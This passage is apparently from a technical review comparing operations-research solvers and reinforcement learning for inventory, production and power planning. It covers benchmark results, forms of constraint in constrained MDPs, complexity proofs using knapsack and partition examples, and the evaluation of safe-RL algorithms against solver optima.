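*gym-invmgmt* (Barati and Hu, 2026) makes a much broader comparison, testing 30 methods in 22 scenarios. All methods send their orders to the same simulator, which cuts each order down to what the supplier can ship. The supply chain is either a nine-site network or a five-site line. Demand is steady, follows real Walmart sales data, or has trends, seasons and sudden jumps. In eight scenarios, customers also remember bad service, so each period with a stock-out lowers future demand by 10 per cent, and each period without one restores only 1 per cent.

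The table gives profit as a percentage of the oracle's. "Informed" methods receive information about future demand from the simulator, and "blind" methods have access only to past demand.

| Method | Steady demand | Changing demand | Customers remember | All | Seconds per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic programming, informed | 97 | 99 | 89 | 95 | 7.68 |
| Stochastic programming, blind | 92 | 61 | 58 | 66 | 10.28 |
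| Deterministic rolling plan, informed | 80 | 50 | 58 | 58 | 1.00 |
| Echelon base-stock rule, informed | 88 | 67 | 71 | 72 | 0.054 |
| PPO-Transformer, informed | 74 | 77 | 71 | 75 | 0.229 |
| Residual RL, informed | 87 | 68 | 73 | 73 | 0.223 |
| DAgger-B (imitation), blind | 95 | 33 | 59 | 53 | 0.273 |

Informed stochastic programming was by far the strongest method that didn't know the future in advance. The informed deterministic plan also had the forecast but scored 37 points lower. Most of that difference comes from preparing for more than one possible future, as the shop did when it ordered 150.

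PPO-Transformer, the best learned policy, uses the type of neural network behind language models and treats each site much as those models treat a word. It scored three points higher than the base-stock rule, a small lead given that both methods' scores varied by 12 points or more between scenarios. With steady demand, the rule scored higher, 88 to 74. Residual RL, which learns a correction to a base-stock rule, scored about the same as the informed rule in the table.

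The learned policies were at a disadvantage because each had to handle every demand pattern on its network without retraining, while the solver made a new plan from the current state. Barati and Hu also trained many of the policies only once per network, so a second training run might have changed the ranking.

The main advantage claimed for learned policies is speed. PPO-Transformer takes 0.229 seconds for an episode of 30 decisions, while informed stochastic programming takes 7.68 seconds. But 7.68 seconds is about a quarter of a second per decision, and a warehouse that orders once a day can wait that long. The difference starts to matter when a retailer has 100,000 products to plan separately. On one machine, the solver would need about seven hours a day and the learned policy about 13 minutes.

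### Who sees which forecast

Access to a forecast changes the ranking as much as the choice of method does. PPO-Transformer with the forecast scores nine points higher than stochastic programming without it, but 20 points lower than stochastic programming with it. When no method has the forecast, stochastic programming leads only narrowly, with 66 points compared with 61 for the (s,S) rule and 60 for SAC, another learned policy.

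With more information, the base-stock rule gained 14 points and Residual RL gained 15, but SAC lost 20, apparently because it trained badly with that information on the five-site line.

The score of 95 is probably too optimistic for a real company, because the simulator gives the informed solver the true average path of future demand, and real forecasts have errors. A company with a decent but imperfect forecast might score between the blind solver's 66 and the informed solver's 95. Most planners have imperfect forecasts, so it would be useful to measure how quickly the solver's lead shrinks as the forecast gets worse.

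A system can also use learning for the forecast and a simpler method to choose the orders. *Multi-Horizon Retail Demand Forecasting with a Cost-Aware Ordering Policy (VN2 Winner Report)* (Szabłowski, 2026) describes a design of this kind that won a retail inventory competition. A machine learning model predicts sales, and a separate ordering policy weighs the cost of shortages against the cost of holding stock.

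### The ASML challenge

ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print computer chips, and its newest ones sell for more than 300 million dollars each. The problem in its 2025 Research Challenge has 14 items, three of them finished products, and nine groups of shared production resources. A plan covers 60 months of cyclical demand.

Helm, Doerr and colleagues (2026) ran the classical methods on it in *Hard Constraints, Smooth Gradients*. The figures are the average monthly cost of holding stock and delivering late, so lower is better.

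| Method | Uses a forecast | Monthly expense |
|---|---|---|
| Base-stock, each item tuned separately | Yes | 278.0 |
| Base-stock, one setting for all items | Yes | 286.2 |
| Stochastic programming | Yes | 286.6 |
| Base-stock, each item tuned separately | No | 296.9 |
| Base-stock, one setting for all items | No | 299.5 |
| Deterministic rolling plan | Yes | 330.5 |

The winning rule gives item $i$ in month $t$ the target

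$$B_{i,t}=m_{i,t}+\theta_i\,s_{i,t},$$

rounded up to a whole number. Here $m_{i,t}$ is the forecast demand over the time it takes to replenish the item and everything downstream of it, $s_{i,t}$ is the standard deviation of that demand, and $\theta_i$ sets the safety margin. With a forecast of 60, a standard deviation of 10 and $\theta_i=1.5$, the target is 75. A search program tries many values of the 14 margins in a simulator and keeps the best. When capacity is too small for every item to reach its target, a second rule shares it out to keep the largest relative shortfall as small as possible.

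This rule beat stochastic programming by 3 per cent, and a learned policy by Helm and colleagues did slightly better than the rule, at 275.4. With one setting for all items, the rule only tied with stochastic programming, and without a forecast it lost.

Textbook settings can do much worse. In a comparative study at ASML, *Integrated production and safety stock planning in high-tech manufacturing* found that safety stocks from classical inventory models left service 13 percentage points below target because the models' assumptions were too restrictive.

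### Where solvers and rules run into trouble

People who favour learned policies reply that solvers become too slow as problems grow and that reorder rules can't handle interacting constraints. The ASML results give some support to both points.

Stochastic programming took 11 days of processor time to evaluate one version of the problem over 1,000 simulated runs of 60 months. That is about 16 seconds per decision, which is fast enough for a company that plans once a month. For a network with 40 items, Helm and colleagues estimated up to 100 days, or nearly two and a half minutes per decision. That is still fast enough for monthly planning, but testing the method thoroughly before relying on it would take a great deal of computing time. Solving time would become a problem much sooner for a grid operator who has to decide every few minutes.

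Limited computing time also makes the solver's plans worse. On one ten-item network with tight capacity and variable demand, plans from stochastic programming cost 542 per period when it looked 16 periods ahead and 609 when it looked only eight ahead. Doubling the lookahead can multiply the running time by up to six, so a planner may have to settle for the shorter lookahead.

The base-stock rule works less well when items compete for the same resource. If one machine makes both a gearbox and the pump that contains it, using the machine for pumps today leaves fewer gearboxes for next month's pumps. The best stock target for one item then depends on the stock of the other, but the rule sets each target separately.

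In the ten-item network, where machines are shared in this way, the tuned base-stock rule had a cost of 558 when the machines were busy 90 per cent of the time, about 3 per cent more than stochastic programming with the longer lookahead. When the machines were busy only half the time, the rule had the lower cost, at 370 compared with 400. The rule also did relatively worse with tighter capacity in the ASML problem, where its lead over stochastic programming shrank from 3 per cent to 0.6 per cent after Helm and colleagues removed one unit of capacity from every resource.

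The strongest classical baseline depends on how tight capacity is, so researchers should compare a learned policy with both a base-stock rule and a solver. A base-stock rule on a network with tight capacity, or a solver with a short lookahead, is much easier to beat than whichever method suits the problem.

### AI that writes the rule

AI can also help design a rule instead of making each decision itself. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. One result was a short formula for assigning computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing capacity on average. Engineers can read and check such a formula before they use it, which is much harder with a neural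 network.

Barati and Hu tried a more modest version for inventory. A language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, chose the settings of a base-stock rule once per episode, and ordinary code placed the orders. This earned 60 per cent of the oracle's profit and took about eight seconds per episode. When the same model chose every order itself, it ordered too much, often gave answers in the wrong format, and took several minutes per episode. The model is tiny by 2026 standards, so a stronger one might choose better settings. To be worth using, it would have to beat the 72 per cent that the informed echelon base-stock rule earned without a language model.

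## Can a cost budget stand for a capacity or a deadline?

A CMDP's cost budget limits the average cost across runs, so a policy can meet the budget and still exceed a capacity in some of them. Suppose a truck has room for 10 units. A solver given this limit as a constraint never loads 11. In a CMDP, the cost could be the number of units loaded, with a budget of 10. A policy that loads 5 units in half of its runs and 15 in the other half would meet that budget, because its average load is 10, but it would overload the truck half the time.

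Deadlines have the same problem. Suppose a machine needs maintenance at least once in three weeks. A policy that services it twice in half of the runs and never in the other half averages one service per run but misses the deadline half the time.

Some limits in OR are averages. A company that promises to deliver 98 per cent of a year's orders on time can make up for a bad week with good ones. But a truck's capacity limits every load, so carrying 5 units tomorrow can't make up for overloading it with 15 today.

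### Four ways to state a limit

McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard constraints on a total cost. With $c_t$ for the cost in step $t$, $d$ for the budget and $H$ for the number of steps, they are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{expected:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t\Big]\le d\\
\text{chance:}\quad & \mathbb{P}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t> d\Big]\le \delta\\
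\text{almost-sure:}\quad & \mathbb{P}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t\le d\Big]=1\\
\text{anytime:}\quad & \mathbb{P}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{k} c_t\le d\ \text{ for every } k\le H\Big]=1
\end{aligned}
$$

The almost-sure and anytime constraints differ only if costs can be negative. Suppose the truck picks up 15 units and later drops off 7. Its final total of 8 satisfies the almost-sure constraint, but it violated the anytime constraint while it had 15 on board. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) gives the example of fuel, where refuelling is a negative cost. A car can't drive now on fuel it will buy later, so the running total has to stay within the tank's capacity throughout.

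An anytime constraint is therefore the right form for most capacities. It also works for the maintenance deadline if the budget can change over time, which McMahan and Zhu's methods allow. Each service has a cost of −1, and the budget is 0 in the first two weeks and −1 in the third.

A chance constraint with $\delta=0.05$ lets the truck exceed its capacity in one run in 20, but puts no limit on the size of the excess. Once the truck is overloaded, another parcel doesn't raise the probability of a violation, so the most profitable policy keeps loading. It also matters whether the probability applies to each week or to the whole run, because a 1 per cent weekly risk becomes a 41 per cent risk over a year if the weeks are independent.

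*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) explains that an expected constraint can guarantee a chance constraint, because the probability of any violation is at most the expected number of violations. With a budget of 0.01 violations per run, at least 99 per cent of runs have no violations. But the two constraints are not equivalent, as *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. If a policy delivers 20 orders late in one run out of 100 and none late in the others, it meets a 1 per cent chance constraint, but its average of 0.2 late orders per run is 20 times the budget.

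*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how much individual runs can vary. At each step, the agent can stop or take an action that brings 1 unit of reward and 1 unit of damage. If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy takes the action five times and stops. If damage only has to average 5, a policy that doesn't track past damage can continue with probability 5/6 at each step. Both policies earn 5 on average, but the random one causes more than 5 units of damage in a third of its runs and more than 10 in 13 per cent.

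*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) strengthens the constraint on expected cost by applying it again after every possible history. The expected cost from that point on must stay within a limit that depends on the current state. This would rule out the factory planner who rushes in a quarter of runs, because the expected number of late orders is four once the planner has chosen to rush. The new limit still applies to an average over what comes next, so the truck example still satisfies it if chance decides between 5 and 15 units after the policy has acted.

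### Packing a truck is already hard

McMahan and Zhu prove that planning under an anytime constraint is NP-hard, even with one state and two actions. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to find the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Suppose the truck with room for 10 units passes three depots, each with one parcel.

| Parcel | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 |
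| B | 5 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 6 |

At each depot, the policy either takes the parcel or leaves it. Taking it gives a reward equal to its value and a cost equal to its weight, and leaving it gives neither. One state is enough because the step number identifies the parcel. A deterministic policy is therefore a choice of parcels, and it satisfies the anytime constraint exactly when those parcels fit within the capacity.

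Five of the eight loads fit, and the best is B and C, with a value of 14. Listing every load works for three parcels, but 50 parcels have more than $10^{15}$ combinations. An algorithm that finds the best policy for every problem of this kind would also solve every knapsack problem. Deciding whether any policy reaches a given reward is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard but a proposed answer can be checked quickly.

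Randomising doesn't help here. If every load the policy might choose has to fit, it may as well always choose the most valuable one.

With an expected constraint, the same problem becomes a small linear program. The unknowns are the probabilities of taking each parcel:

$$\max_{0\le p\le 1}\ 10p_A+8p_B+6p_C\quad\text{subject to}\quad 6p_A+5p_B+5p_C\le 10 .$$

The best solution always takes A, takes B with probability 0.8 and never takes C. It earns 16.4 on average, more than any load that fits, and the truck carries 11 units in 80 per cent of runs.

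If the cost is the weight, the Lagrangian method also can't find the best load that fits. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of weight, parcel A is worth taking while $\lambda$ is below 1.67, B while it is below 1.6, and C while it is below 1.2. As the penalty rises, the policy drops C, then B, then A, so no penalty makes it leave A and take B and C.

A small change in a strict limit can also cause a large change in the best value. If the truck's capacity falls from 10 to 9.9, B and C no longer fit together, and the best value drops from 14 to 10. Under the expected constraint, it drops only from 16.4 to 16.24. McMahan and Zhu prove that the best value under an anytime constraint can jump in this way when costs or budgets change, and say that this rules out standard approaches such as linear programming.

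### Two limits at once

If the truck may leave parcels behind, an empty truck is always a feasible plan. With two limits, finding any feasible plan can be hard.

Suppose parcels weighing 4, 5, 5 and 6 units arrive in that order, and each must go on one of two trucks that can carry 10 units each. The only split that works puts the 4 and the 6 on one truck and the two 5s on the other. If a policy puts the 4 and the first 5 on the same truck, it hasn't exceeded any limit yet, but the second 5 then has to go on the other truck, and the 6 won't fit on either.

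Deciding whether such a split exists is the partition problem, which is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu use it to prove that finding any feasible policy is NP-hard under two anytime constraints. Accepting, say, half the best reward doesn't make the problem easier, because the algorithm would still have to find a feasible policy.

Constraining only the expected load hides this difficulty. If the parcel of 4 is left out and each truck has room for 8, no split works, because the loads are 16 and 0, 11 and 5, or 10 and 6. But a policy that flips a fair coin for each parcel puts 8 units on each truck on average, so it meets both budgets even though it overloads a truck in every run.

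These results describe the worst case. Mixed-integer programs are also NP-hard, yet analysts routinely solve them, so NP-hardness is no reason to give up on strict limits. It does suggest that the linear program for expected costs is fast partly because it solves an easier problem than enforcing strict limits.

### Adding the load to the state

A policy's input needs to include how much of a limit has already been used. McMahan and Zhu show this with an example that fits the truck. At the first depot, the truck has to take either 10 units or none, with equal probability. The second depot offers another 10 units, worth 100. A policy that receives the current load as input accepts only when the truck is empty, so it earns 50 on average and never overloads. Without that input, a policy can rule out overloading only by always refusing, so it earns nothing.

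An expected budget of 10 would allow the second policy to accept half the time. It would also earn 50, but the truck would carry 20 units in a quarter of runs. Lowering the budget to leave a safety margin doesn't solve this. With a budget of 8, the policy accepts 30 per cent of the time and overloads the truck in 15 per cent of runs. Overloading stops only at a budget of 5, where the policy earns nothing.

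The remedy is to add the cost so far, $u$, to the state and allow only actions that can't push it over the budget. When costs are known in advance, the highest expected reward from step $t$ onwards satisfies

$$V_t(s,u)=\max_{a:\,u+c_t(s,a)\le d}\Big[r_t(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}\big(s',\,u+c_t(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

For the three parcels, the calculation starts at the last depot. A truck that arrives there carrying 0 or 5 units can take C and earn 6, but a truck carrying 6 units can't. At the second depot, an empty truck should take B, which earns 8 now and allows it to earn 6 later, while a truck already carrying A can earn nothing more. The best policy at the first depot is therefore to leave A, which earns 14 in total instead of 10.

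McMahan and Zhu prove that the best policy for the enlarged problem is also the best under the anytime constraint. The enlarged problem is an ordinary MDP, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train on it.

Tracking a running total increases the number of states. A truck with whole-number parcels has only 11 possible loads, so this small problem stays easy. The method slows down when costs have many digits, because almost every combination then has a different total. With 15 steps and random decimal costs, McMahan and Zhu's exact method took about a minute. Many limits are probably a bigger problem for planning. Ten separate limits with 11 possible totals each would multiply the number of states by almost 26 billion. But some limits don't need a new counter, because the state already contains the relevant information. The factory's state, for example, already includes its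 stock and the weeks since maintenance.

*Saute RL* (2022) brought this idea to safe reinforcement learning by adding the remaining safety budget to the state. The reward becomes minus infinity once the budget runs out, according to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026). A large finite penalty usually produces nearly the same policy.

*Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) combines the remaining budget with an action mask, so the policy can never exceed the budget as long as doing nothing is always possible and uses none of it. This works for fuel or money but not for a deadline, because doing nothing may make the policy miss it. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) goes further, for policies that learn from recorded data. For each state and remaining budget, it defines a set of actions that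 keep the policy within a region where safe actions remain available.

In an example by Gan and Mandal, two kinds of run end with the same choice of whether to accept a reward of 1 that comes with a cost of 1. The limit allows this cost in one kind of run but not in the other. A policy that remembers how the run began can accept when the limit allows it, while a policy without memory must always refuse. Memory can also make the calculation easier. Finding even a nearly optimal policy that has no memory is NP-hard. For policies with memory, Gan and Mandal's algorithm gets as close to the best reward as desired in polynomial time, if small violations of the limit are acceptable.

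Keeping a running total doesn't always produce a strict limit. Yu and colleagues add the accumulated violation to the state and use it to set the penalty, so they don't need a changing multiplier. They prove that the total violation over $T$ steps grows at most roughly as $\sqrt T$. The average violation per step therefore falls towards zero, but after a million steps the total can still be around 1,000, ignoring constants. That may be acceptable for a limit on a long-run average, such as power consumption, but not for a truck's capacity.

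The term "hard violation" can also mislead. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, use it for a total in which policies that average less than the budget can't offset those that average more. Suppose the budget is one late order, and training uses a policy that averages none and then a policy that averages two. The "soft" violation, which allows offsetting, is 0, and the "hard" violation is 1. Both measures still use each policy's average, and Zhou and colleagues say that their guarantees don't imply safety in every episode during learning.

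### Rounding the costs or the rewards

If the exact calculation is too slow, a planner can accept a small overrun. McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of a small unit $\ell$, so that many slightly different totals become the same. Over $H$ steps, the true total can exceed the budget by at most $H\ell$. For a truck with a 10-tonne limit and 20 stops, rounding weights down to multiples of 5 kilograms would leave about 2,000 possible loads and allow an overrun of at most 100 kilograms. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy that stays within the true limit.

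A planner who can't accept any overrun can run the same method with a limit of 9.9 tonnes. The risk is a drop like the one from 14 to 10. On McMahan and Zhu's random test problems, though, the two versions earned similar amounts even in the worst of ten trials. Rounding also took only about two seconds for 100 steps.

McMahan's 2025 algorithm extends the slight-overrun approach to chance constraints and to combinations of different constraints. The policy divides its remaining budget among the states that might come next, rather than tracking only past cost. The running time is polynomial only if the number of constraints is fixed, so this guarantee is of little use for a power grid with 480 possible violations.

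McMahan's 2024 paper rounds the rewards instead of the costs. Its algorithm finds the lowest-cost policy that earns at least a given reward, then finds the largest such reward that fits within the budget. In the truck example, the lightest load worth at least 14 weighs 10 units, which fits, and the lightest worth at least 15 weighs 11, which does not, so the best possible value is 14. Because the costs stay exact, the deterministic policy meets the limit and gives up only a small, chosen amount of reward.

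This works for a single expected, almost-sure or anytime constraint. The result is mainly theoretical because the bound on the running time grows with the seventh power of the number of steps, which is a factor of about 22 billion for 30 steps.

Accepting a small overrun doesn't help with a logical rule, because a machine can't be slightly under maintenance.

### When the budget is zero

Expected and strict constraints agree when costs are never negative and the budget is zero. An average of non-negative costs is zero only if every cost with positive weight is zero, so a policy that meets the expected constraint has zero cost in every run, apart from events with probability zero. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) uses this fact to apply standard CMDP methods to hard constraints.

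For the truck, the cost should then be the number of units above capacity, not the whole load. A load of 5 has a cost of 0 and a load of 15 has a cost of 5, so the average is 2.5 and the policy fails, as it should.

This doesn't make the knapsack problem easy. The simulator needs the load to compute the excess, so the load has to be part of the state. The linear program then has to cover every possible load, which makes it larger and harder to solve.

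A zero budget causes a problem for the Lagrangian method because the cost can never be under budget, so the multiplier never falls. This does no harm in the two-policy factory. With the same step size of 0.5, rush adds 2 to the multiplier in each round until it reaches 8, where careful scores higher and the multiplier stops rising. But a neural network that explores at random rarely has a cost of exactly zero. If it still delivers an average of 0.1 orders late, the multiplier grows by another 50 over 1,000 rounds. The penalty for a single late order is then more than half of a run's reward, and the policy may become far too cautious.

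The theory also helps less when the budget is zero. Zhou and colleagues assume that some policy stays below the limit by a margin $\theta$ (Slater's condition). If the total reward is at most 1, the best multiplier is then at most $1/\theta$. A budget of zero leaves no margin, so this bound doesn't apply. A finite multiplier may still be enough, as it is in the factory, but nobody knows in advance how large it must be.

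Wagner and colleagues show a different problem with CPO in a two-step example. The best policy enters a risky state and then takes the safe action there. Early in training, the policy still sometimes takes the unsafe action in that state, so entering it raises the expected cost. CPO therefore never increases the probability of entering, even though the state is harmless to a policy that acts correctly there. A policy that runs a factory could similarly learn to refuse a difficult but profitable product because the first attempts to make it went wrong.

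Wagner and colleagues' own method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available nearby, so the agent can learn the safe action in a state instead of avoiding the state. In finite problems, an idealised version converges to zero cost and to the highest reward possible at that cost. The practical version approximates those updates, so it doesn't have the same guarantee. They report high safety and good task performance on Safety-Gymnasium.

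### What an allowance of 25 permits

Ramanujam and colleagues describe a CMDP as requiring the policy to remain within a set of safe outcomes at all times. Their experiments require much less, an average cost of at most 25 per episode. Most of their environments have no randomness, so a deterministic policy has the same cost in every run. The average then equals the cost of each run, but the policy can pass while breaking limits every time. In a random environment, it could also pass with a cost of 250 in one run out of ten and zero in the rest. Wachi and colleagues' inequality doesn't help here, because it only bounds the probability of a violation at 25, and no probability exceeds 1.

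Wagner and colleagues argue that setting a positive threshold confuses the problem's definition with a setting of the algorithm. That criticism seems right for tank capacities and maintenance deadlines, but it is less convincing for wear and other effects that a plant can tolerate in small amounts.

The allowance also makes the comparison with a solver unfair. The solver's plan satisfies every constraint, so a policy that uses its allowance could earn more than the solver's optimum, as the random truck policy earned 16.4 when the best load that fitted was worth 14. A planning benchmark should therefore set the budget for hard limits to zero, and report the share of runs without a violation and the cost of the worst run. It would first have to separate real violations from the cost of corrections, because even a sensible policy may need corrections in the resource task network.

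Testing in random environments also requires many more runs than the ten that Ramanujam and colleagues used. A policy that breaks a limit in one run out of four has about a 6 per cent chance of completing ten runs without a violation. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a policy breaks a limit in fewer than 1 per cent of runs requires about 300 runs without a violation.

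## Are planning problems harder than robot tasks, and why?

Ramanujam and colleagues conclude that current safe reinforcement learning algorithms perform poorly on problems with yes/no decisions or nonconvex constraints, but their results are more mixed. In five of the nine environments, at least one algorithm came reasonably close to the solver's optimum, and three of those five involve yes/no or whole-number decisions. Some of the failures may come from short training or from the way a policy has to express its decisions, rather than from the difficulty of the planning problems themselves.

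### How the experiment worked

The eight algorithms differ in the data they learn from and in how they handle the cost. OmniSafe's *Supported Algorithms* divides them into *on-policy* algorithms, which learn only from runs of the current policy, and *off-policy* algorithms, which also reuse stored runs of earlier versions.

| Algorithm | Type | How it handles the cost |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | On-policy | Predicts the cost of each small update and keeps it within the budget |
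| FOCOPS | On-policy | Solves a similar problem with a simpler formula |
| TRPOLag | On-policy | Makes small updates, with a Lagrange multiplier on the cost |
| P3O | On-policy | Adds a penalty that grows while the policy is over budget |
| OnCRPO | On-policy | Improves the reward when within budget and reduces the cost when over it |
| DDPGLag | Off-policy | Trains a deterministic policy with a Lagrange multiplier |
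| SACLag | Off-policy | Trains a randomised policy with a Lagrange multiplier |
| SACPID | Off-policy | Trains the same kind of policy, but a PID controller sets the multiplier |

Ramanujam and colleagues trained the algorithms on a cloud machine with four virtual processors and one graphics card. On each problem, CPO, TRPOLag and OnCRPO took almost the same time, from seven minutes on the resource task network to about four and a half hours on unit commitment. The off-policy algorithms usually took at least twice as long.

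Each trained policy then ran for ten episodes. Because most of the environments are deterministic, these episodes don't show how much the result would change if training were repeated with different random seeds.

### Which problems the algorithms solved

An algorithm solves an environment to "reasonable optimality" if its reward is less than 35 per cent below the solver's optimum and its cost is below 25. Rewards are negative where an environment counts only spending, so −218,334 is worse than −197,258. The first table shows the best policy that met both conditions in each environment.

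| Environment | Size | Optimum | Best passing policy | Shortfall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 11 ordering routes, 30 days | 11,266 | OnCRPO, 7,599 | 33% | 0 |
| Maintenance, fixed failure time | 3 compressors, 31 days | −1,222 | TRPOLag, −1,273 | 4% | 19.85 |
| Unit commitment, no network | 5 generators, 24 hours | −197,258 | TRPOLag, −218,334 | 11% | 9.19 |
| Unit commitment, with network | 5 generators, 5 lines, 24 hours | −264,104 | OnCRPO, −313,897 | 19% | 0 |
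| Grid storage | 3 generators, 3 batteries, 24 hours | −54,173 | SACLag, −68,691 | 27% | 0.03 |
| Expansion planning | 5 regions, 10 periods | −267.7 | OnCRPO, −298 | 11% | 0 |

No algorithm passed in the other four environments. In most rows of the next table, the algorithm with the highest reward is not the one with the lowest cost.

| Environment | Size | Optimum | Highest reward | Lowest cost |
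|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blending | 4 blenders, 6 periods | 1,800 | 524 | 180 |
| Resource task network | 3 tasks, 30 periods | 364 | −12 | 71 |
| State task network | Same plant, 30 periods | 364 | −10 | 71 |
| Air separation | 168 hours | −6,598 | −7,295 | 11,748 |

Some passes and failures are very narrow. In the inventory environment, OnCRPO passed with a shortfall of 32.6 per cent, while CPO failed with 35.2 and TRPOLag with 36.1. In the maintenance environment with a fixed failure time, OnCRPO failed because its cost was 25.56. Grid storage changed category between the two versions of the paper. The best of the original five algorithms fell 67 per cent short of the optimum, but SACLag, added later, passed. So whether a problem counts as "unsolved" depends on which algorithms somebody has tried.

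The percentages aren't fully comparable either, because they depend on what the reward includes. If a power company has to spend at least 1,000 on fuel and its policy wastes another 100, the shortfall is 10 per cent. If a factory's best plan earns 1,000 in sales and spends 900, the same waste wipes out its profit, a shortfall of 100 per cent. Unit commitment counts only spending, while the task networks count sales minus spending and penalties, which makes their shortfalls look larger. The task-network results are still bad, since every published reward is negative and the solver's plan earns 364.

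The failures on the two task networks should probably count as one. Both networks describe the same plant, and they have the same optimum because the case study lets each task run on only one piece of equipment in both versions.

### TRPOLag and the trouble with ranking

Ramanujam and colleagues rank TRPOLag first overall, in a ranking based on *Pareto efficiency*. An algorithm is Pareto-efficient in an environment if no other algorithm does at least as well on both reward and cost and better on at least one.

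This standard makes sense when all the candidates are roughly safe, but it can favour policies that ignore the limits. SACLag was Pareto-efficient in four of the main environments, which, judging by the published figures, were the two maintenance versions, grid storage and blending. Its cost was above 11,000 in three of them. In the maintenance environment with a fixed failure time, it spent 274, less than a quarter of what the solver's plan spends, and its cost was 11,461. It presumably saved much of the electricity by not producing the gas that customers needed. DDPGLag did something similar in expansion planning, where it spent 19 instead of 268 and had a cost of 689,140.

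OnCRPO passed in four of the six rows in the table of solved problems, and TRPOLag and CPO passed in three each. TRPOLag and CPO also had low costs and good rewards in the maintenance version with random failures. SACLag passed only on grid storage, and P3O, DDPGLag and SACPID never passed.

Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that the off-policy algorithms do worse because they reuse data from older policies, so their cost estimates may not fit the current policy. That seems reasonable, although SACLag's result on grid storage shows that reusing old data doesn't always hurt performance.

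### Four features that could make planning hard

Ramanujam and colleagues attribute the failures to the structure of the problems. A small change in an action can make it infeasible, some decisions are yes/no choices, constraints link decisions made at different times, and a mistake may not cause a violation until much later. Robot tasks have versions of all four features, so the question is how much the two kinds of problem differ.

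When a policy switches a generator on or off with a continuous number, a tiny change in that number near the threshold can cut the output from 100 megawatts to zero. A robot also faces sudden changes, because moving one centimetre further can make it touch a vase and raise the cost from 0 to 1. But its position and its progress towards the goal barely change over that centimetre, and its lidar readings show the vase getting closer. The policy gets no such warning before the generator switches off, and the whole power balance changes at once.

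The clearest difference is probably that planning problems involve yes/no decisions. A robot can approach a button slightly more directly after each update, but a policy must either start a generator or leave it off.

In both planning problems and robot tasks, earlier actions limit later ones. A generator that starts at six and has a minimum running time of three hours has to run until at least nine. A fast robot can't stop immediately, so the safe speed now depends on what lies ahead. In both cases the policy's input includes the necessary information, which is the generator's on/off history or the robot's speed.

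Delays look longer in planning mainly because people measure them in days. If a plant puts off maintenance and a compressor fails ten days later, ten daily decisions separate the mistake from the failure. A robot that makes 20 decisions a second and brakes half a second too late also has ten decisions between the mistake and the collision. Episodes are also much shorter in the planning suite. Blending has six steps, while a Safety Gym episode has 1,000.

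### Unit commitment has all four features

Four algorithms solved the version of unit commitment without a network, even though it has yes/no decisions, sharp thresholds and limits that last for hours. The structural explanation does not easily account for this result.

The details of the environment suggest why it was learnable. Suppose the generator that started at six has to run until nine, and the policy tries to switch it off at eight. The environment keeps it running and adds a fixed cost in the same hour, so the cost doesn't have to be traced to an earlier decision and the mistake doesn't disrupt the rest of the day. If the policy changes the generator's output too fast, the cost grows with the size of the excess, so a slightly smaller change lowers the cost slightly.

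The reward also responds to small improvements, because producing one more megawatt reduces the penalty for unmet demand even when the overall plan is poor. The main delayed effect, a morning shortage after a generator was switched off overnight, reduces the reward instead of adding to the cost.

A policy can still exploit the fact that reward and constraint violations are measured separately. P3O had no constraint violations, but its spending, including penalties for unmet demand, was 2.8 times the optimum. A policy can get such a result by leaving the generators alone and letting customers go without power.

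The version with a network supports the structural explanation better. It spreads the five generators and the demand over four locations connected by five power lines. CPO and OnCRPO did about as well as before, with shortfalls of 21 and 19 per cent. But TRPOLag's shortfall rose from 11 to 110 per cent and FOCOPS's from 12 to 123 per cent, though both kept their costs low. The added decisions control how power flows through the lines and are all continuous, so coupling between decisions made the problem harder for these two algorithms without any extra yes/no choices.

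Air separation also shows that yes/no decisions don't separate the solved environments from the unsolved ones. The policy mixes several production profiles by giving each a continuous weight, which involves fewer yes/no choices than unit commitment. Every algorithm came within 35 per cent of the optimal reward, but all had a cost above 11,700.

### The same algorithms on robots

The planning suite's experiments include no robot tasks, so they can't show that planning is harder. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* reports results for CPO, FOCOPS, P3O and TRPOLag on Safety-Gymnasium after ten million training steps, with the same cost limit of 25. The table gives average reward, then average cost. PPO does not use the limit.

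| Task | PPO | CPO | FOCOPS | P3O | TRPOLag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point to goal, level 1 | 25.4 / 56 | 20.5 / 29 | 15.0 / 34 | 1.6 / 31 | 18.5 / 23 |
| Point to goal, level 2 | 25.5 / 159 | 2.5 / 41 | 2.2 / 38 | 0.3 / 66 | 4.6 / 26 |
| Car to goal, level 2 | 29.9 / 194 | 3.6 / 33 | 2.1 / 32 | −0.1 / 44 | 3.7 / 40 |
| Car to button, level 2 | 21.4 / 313 | 0.2 / 49 | 1.1 / 47 | 0.1 / 86 | −1.7 / 20 |

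On the level 2 tasks, the constrained algorithms earned over 80 per cent less reward than PPO and still usually exceeded the limit. Except for P3O, the same algorithms did much better on unit commitment without a network.

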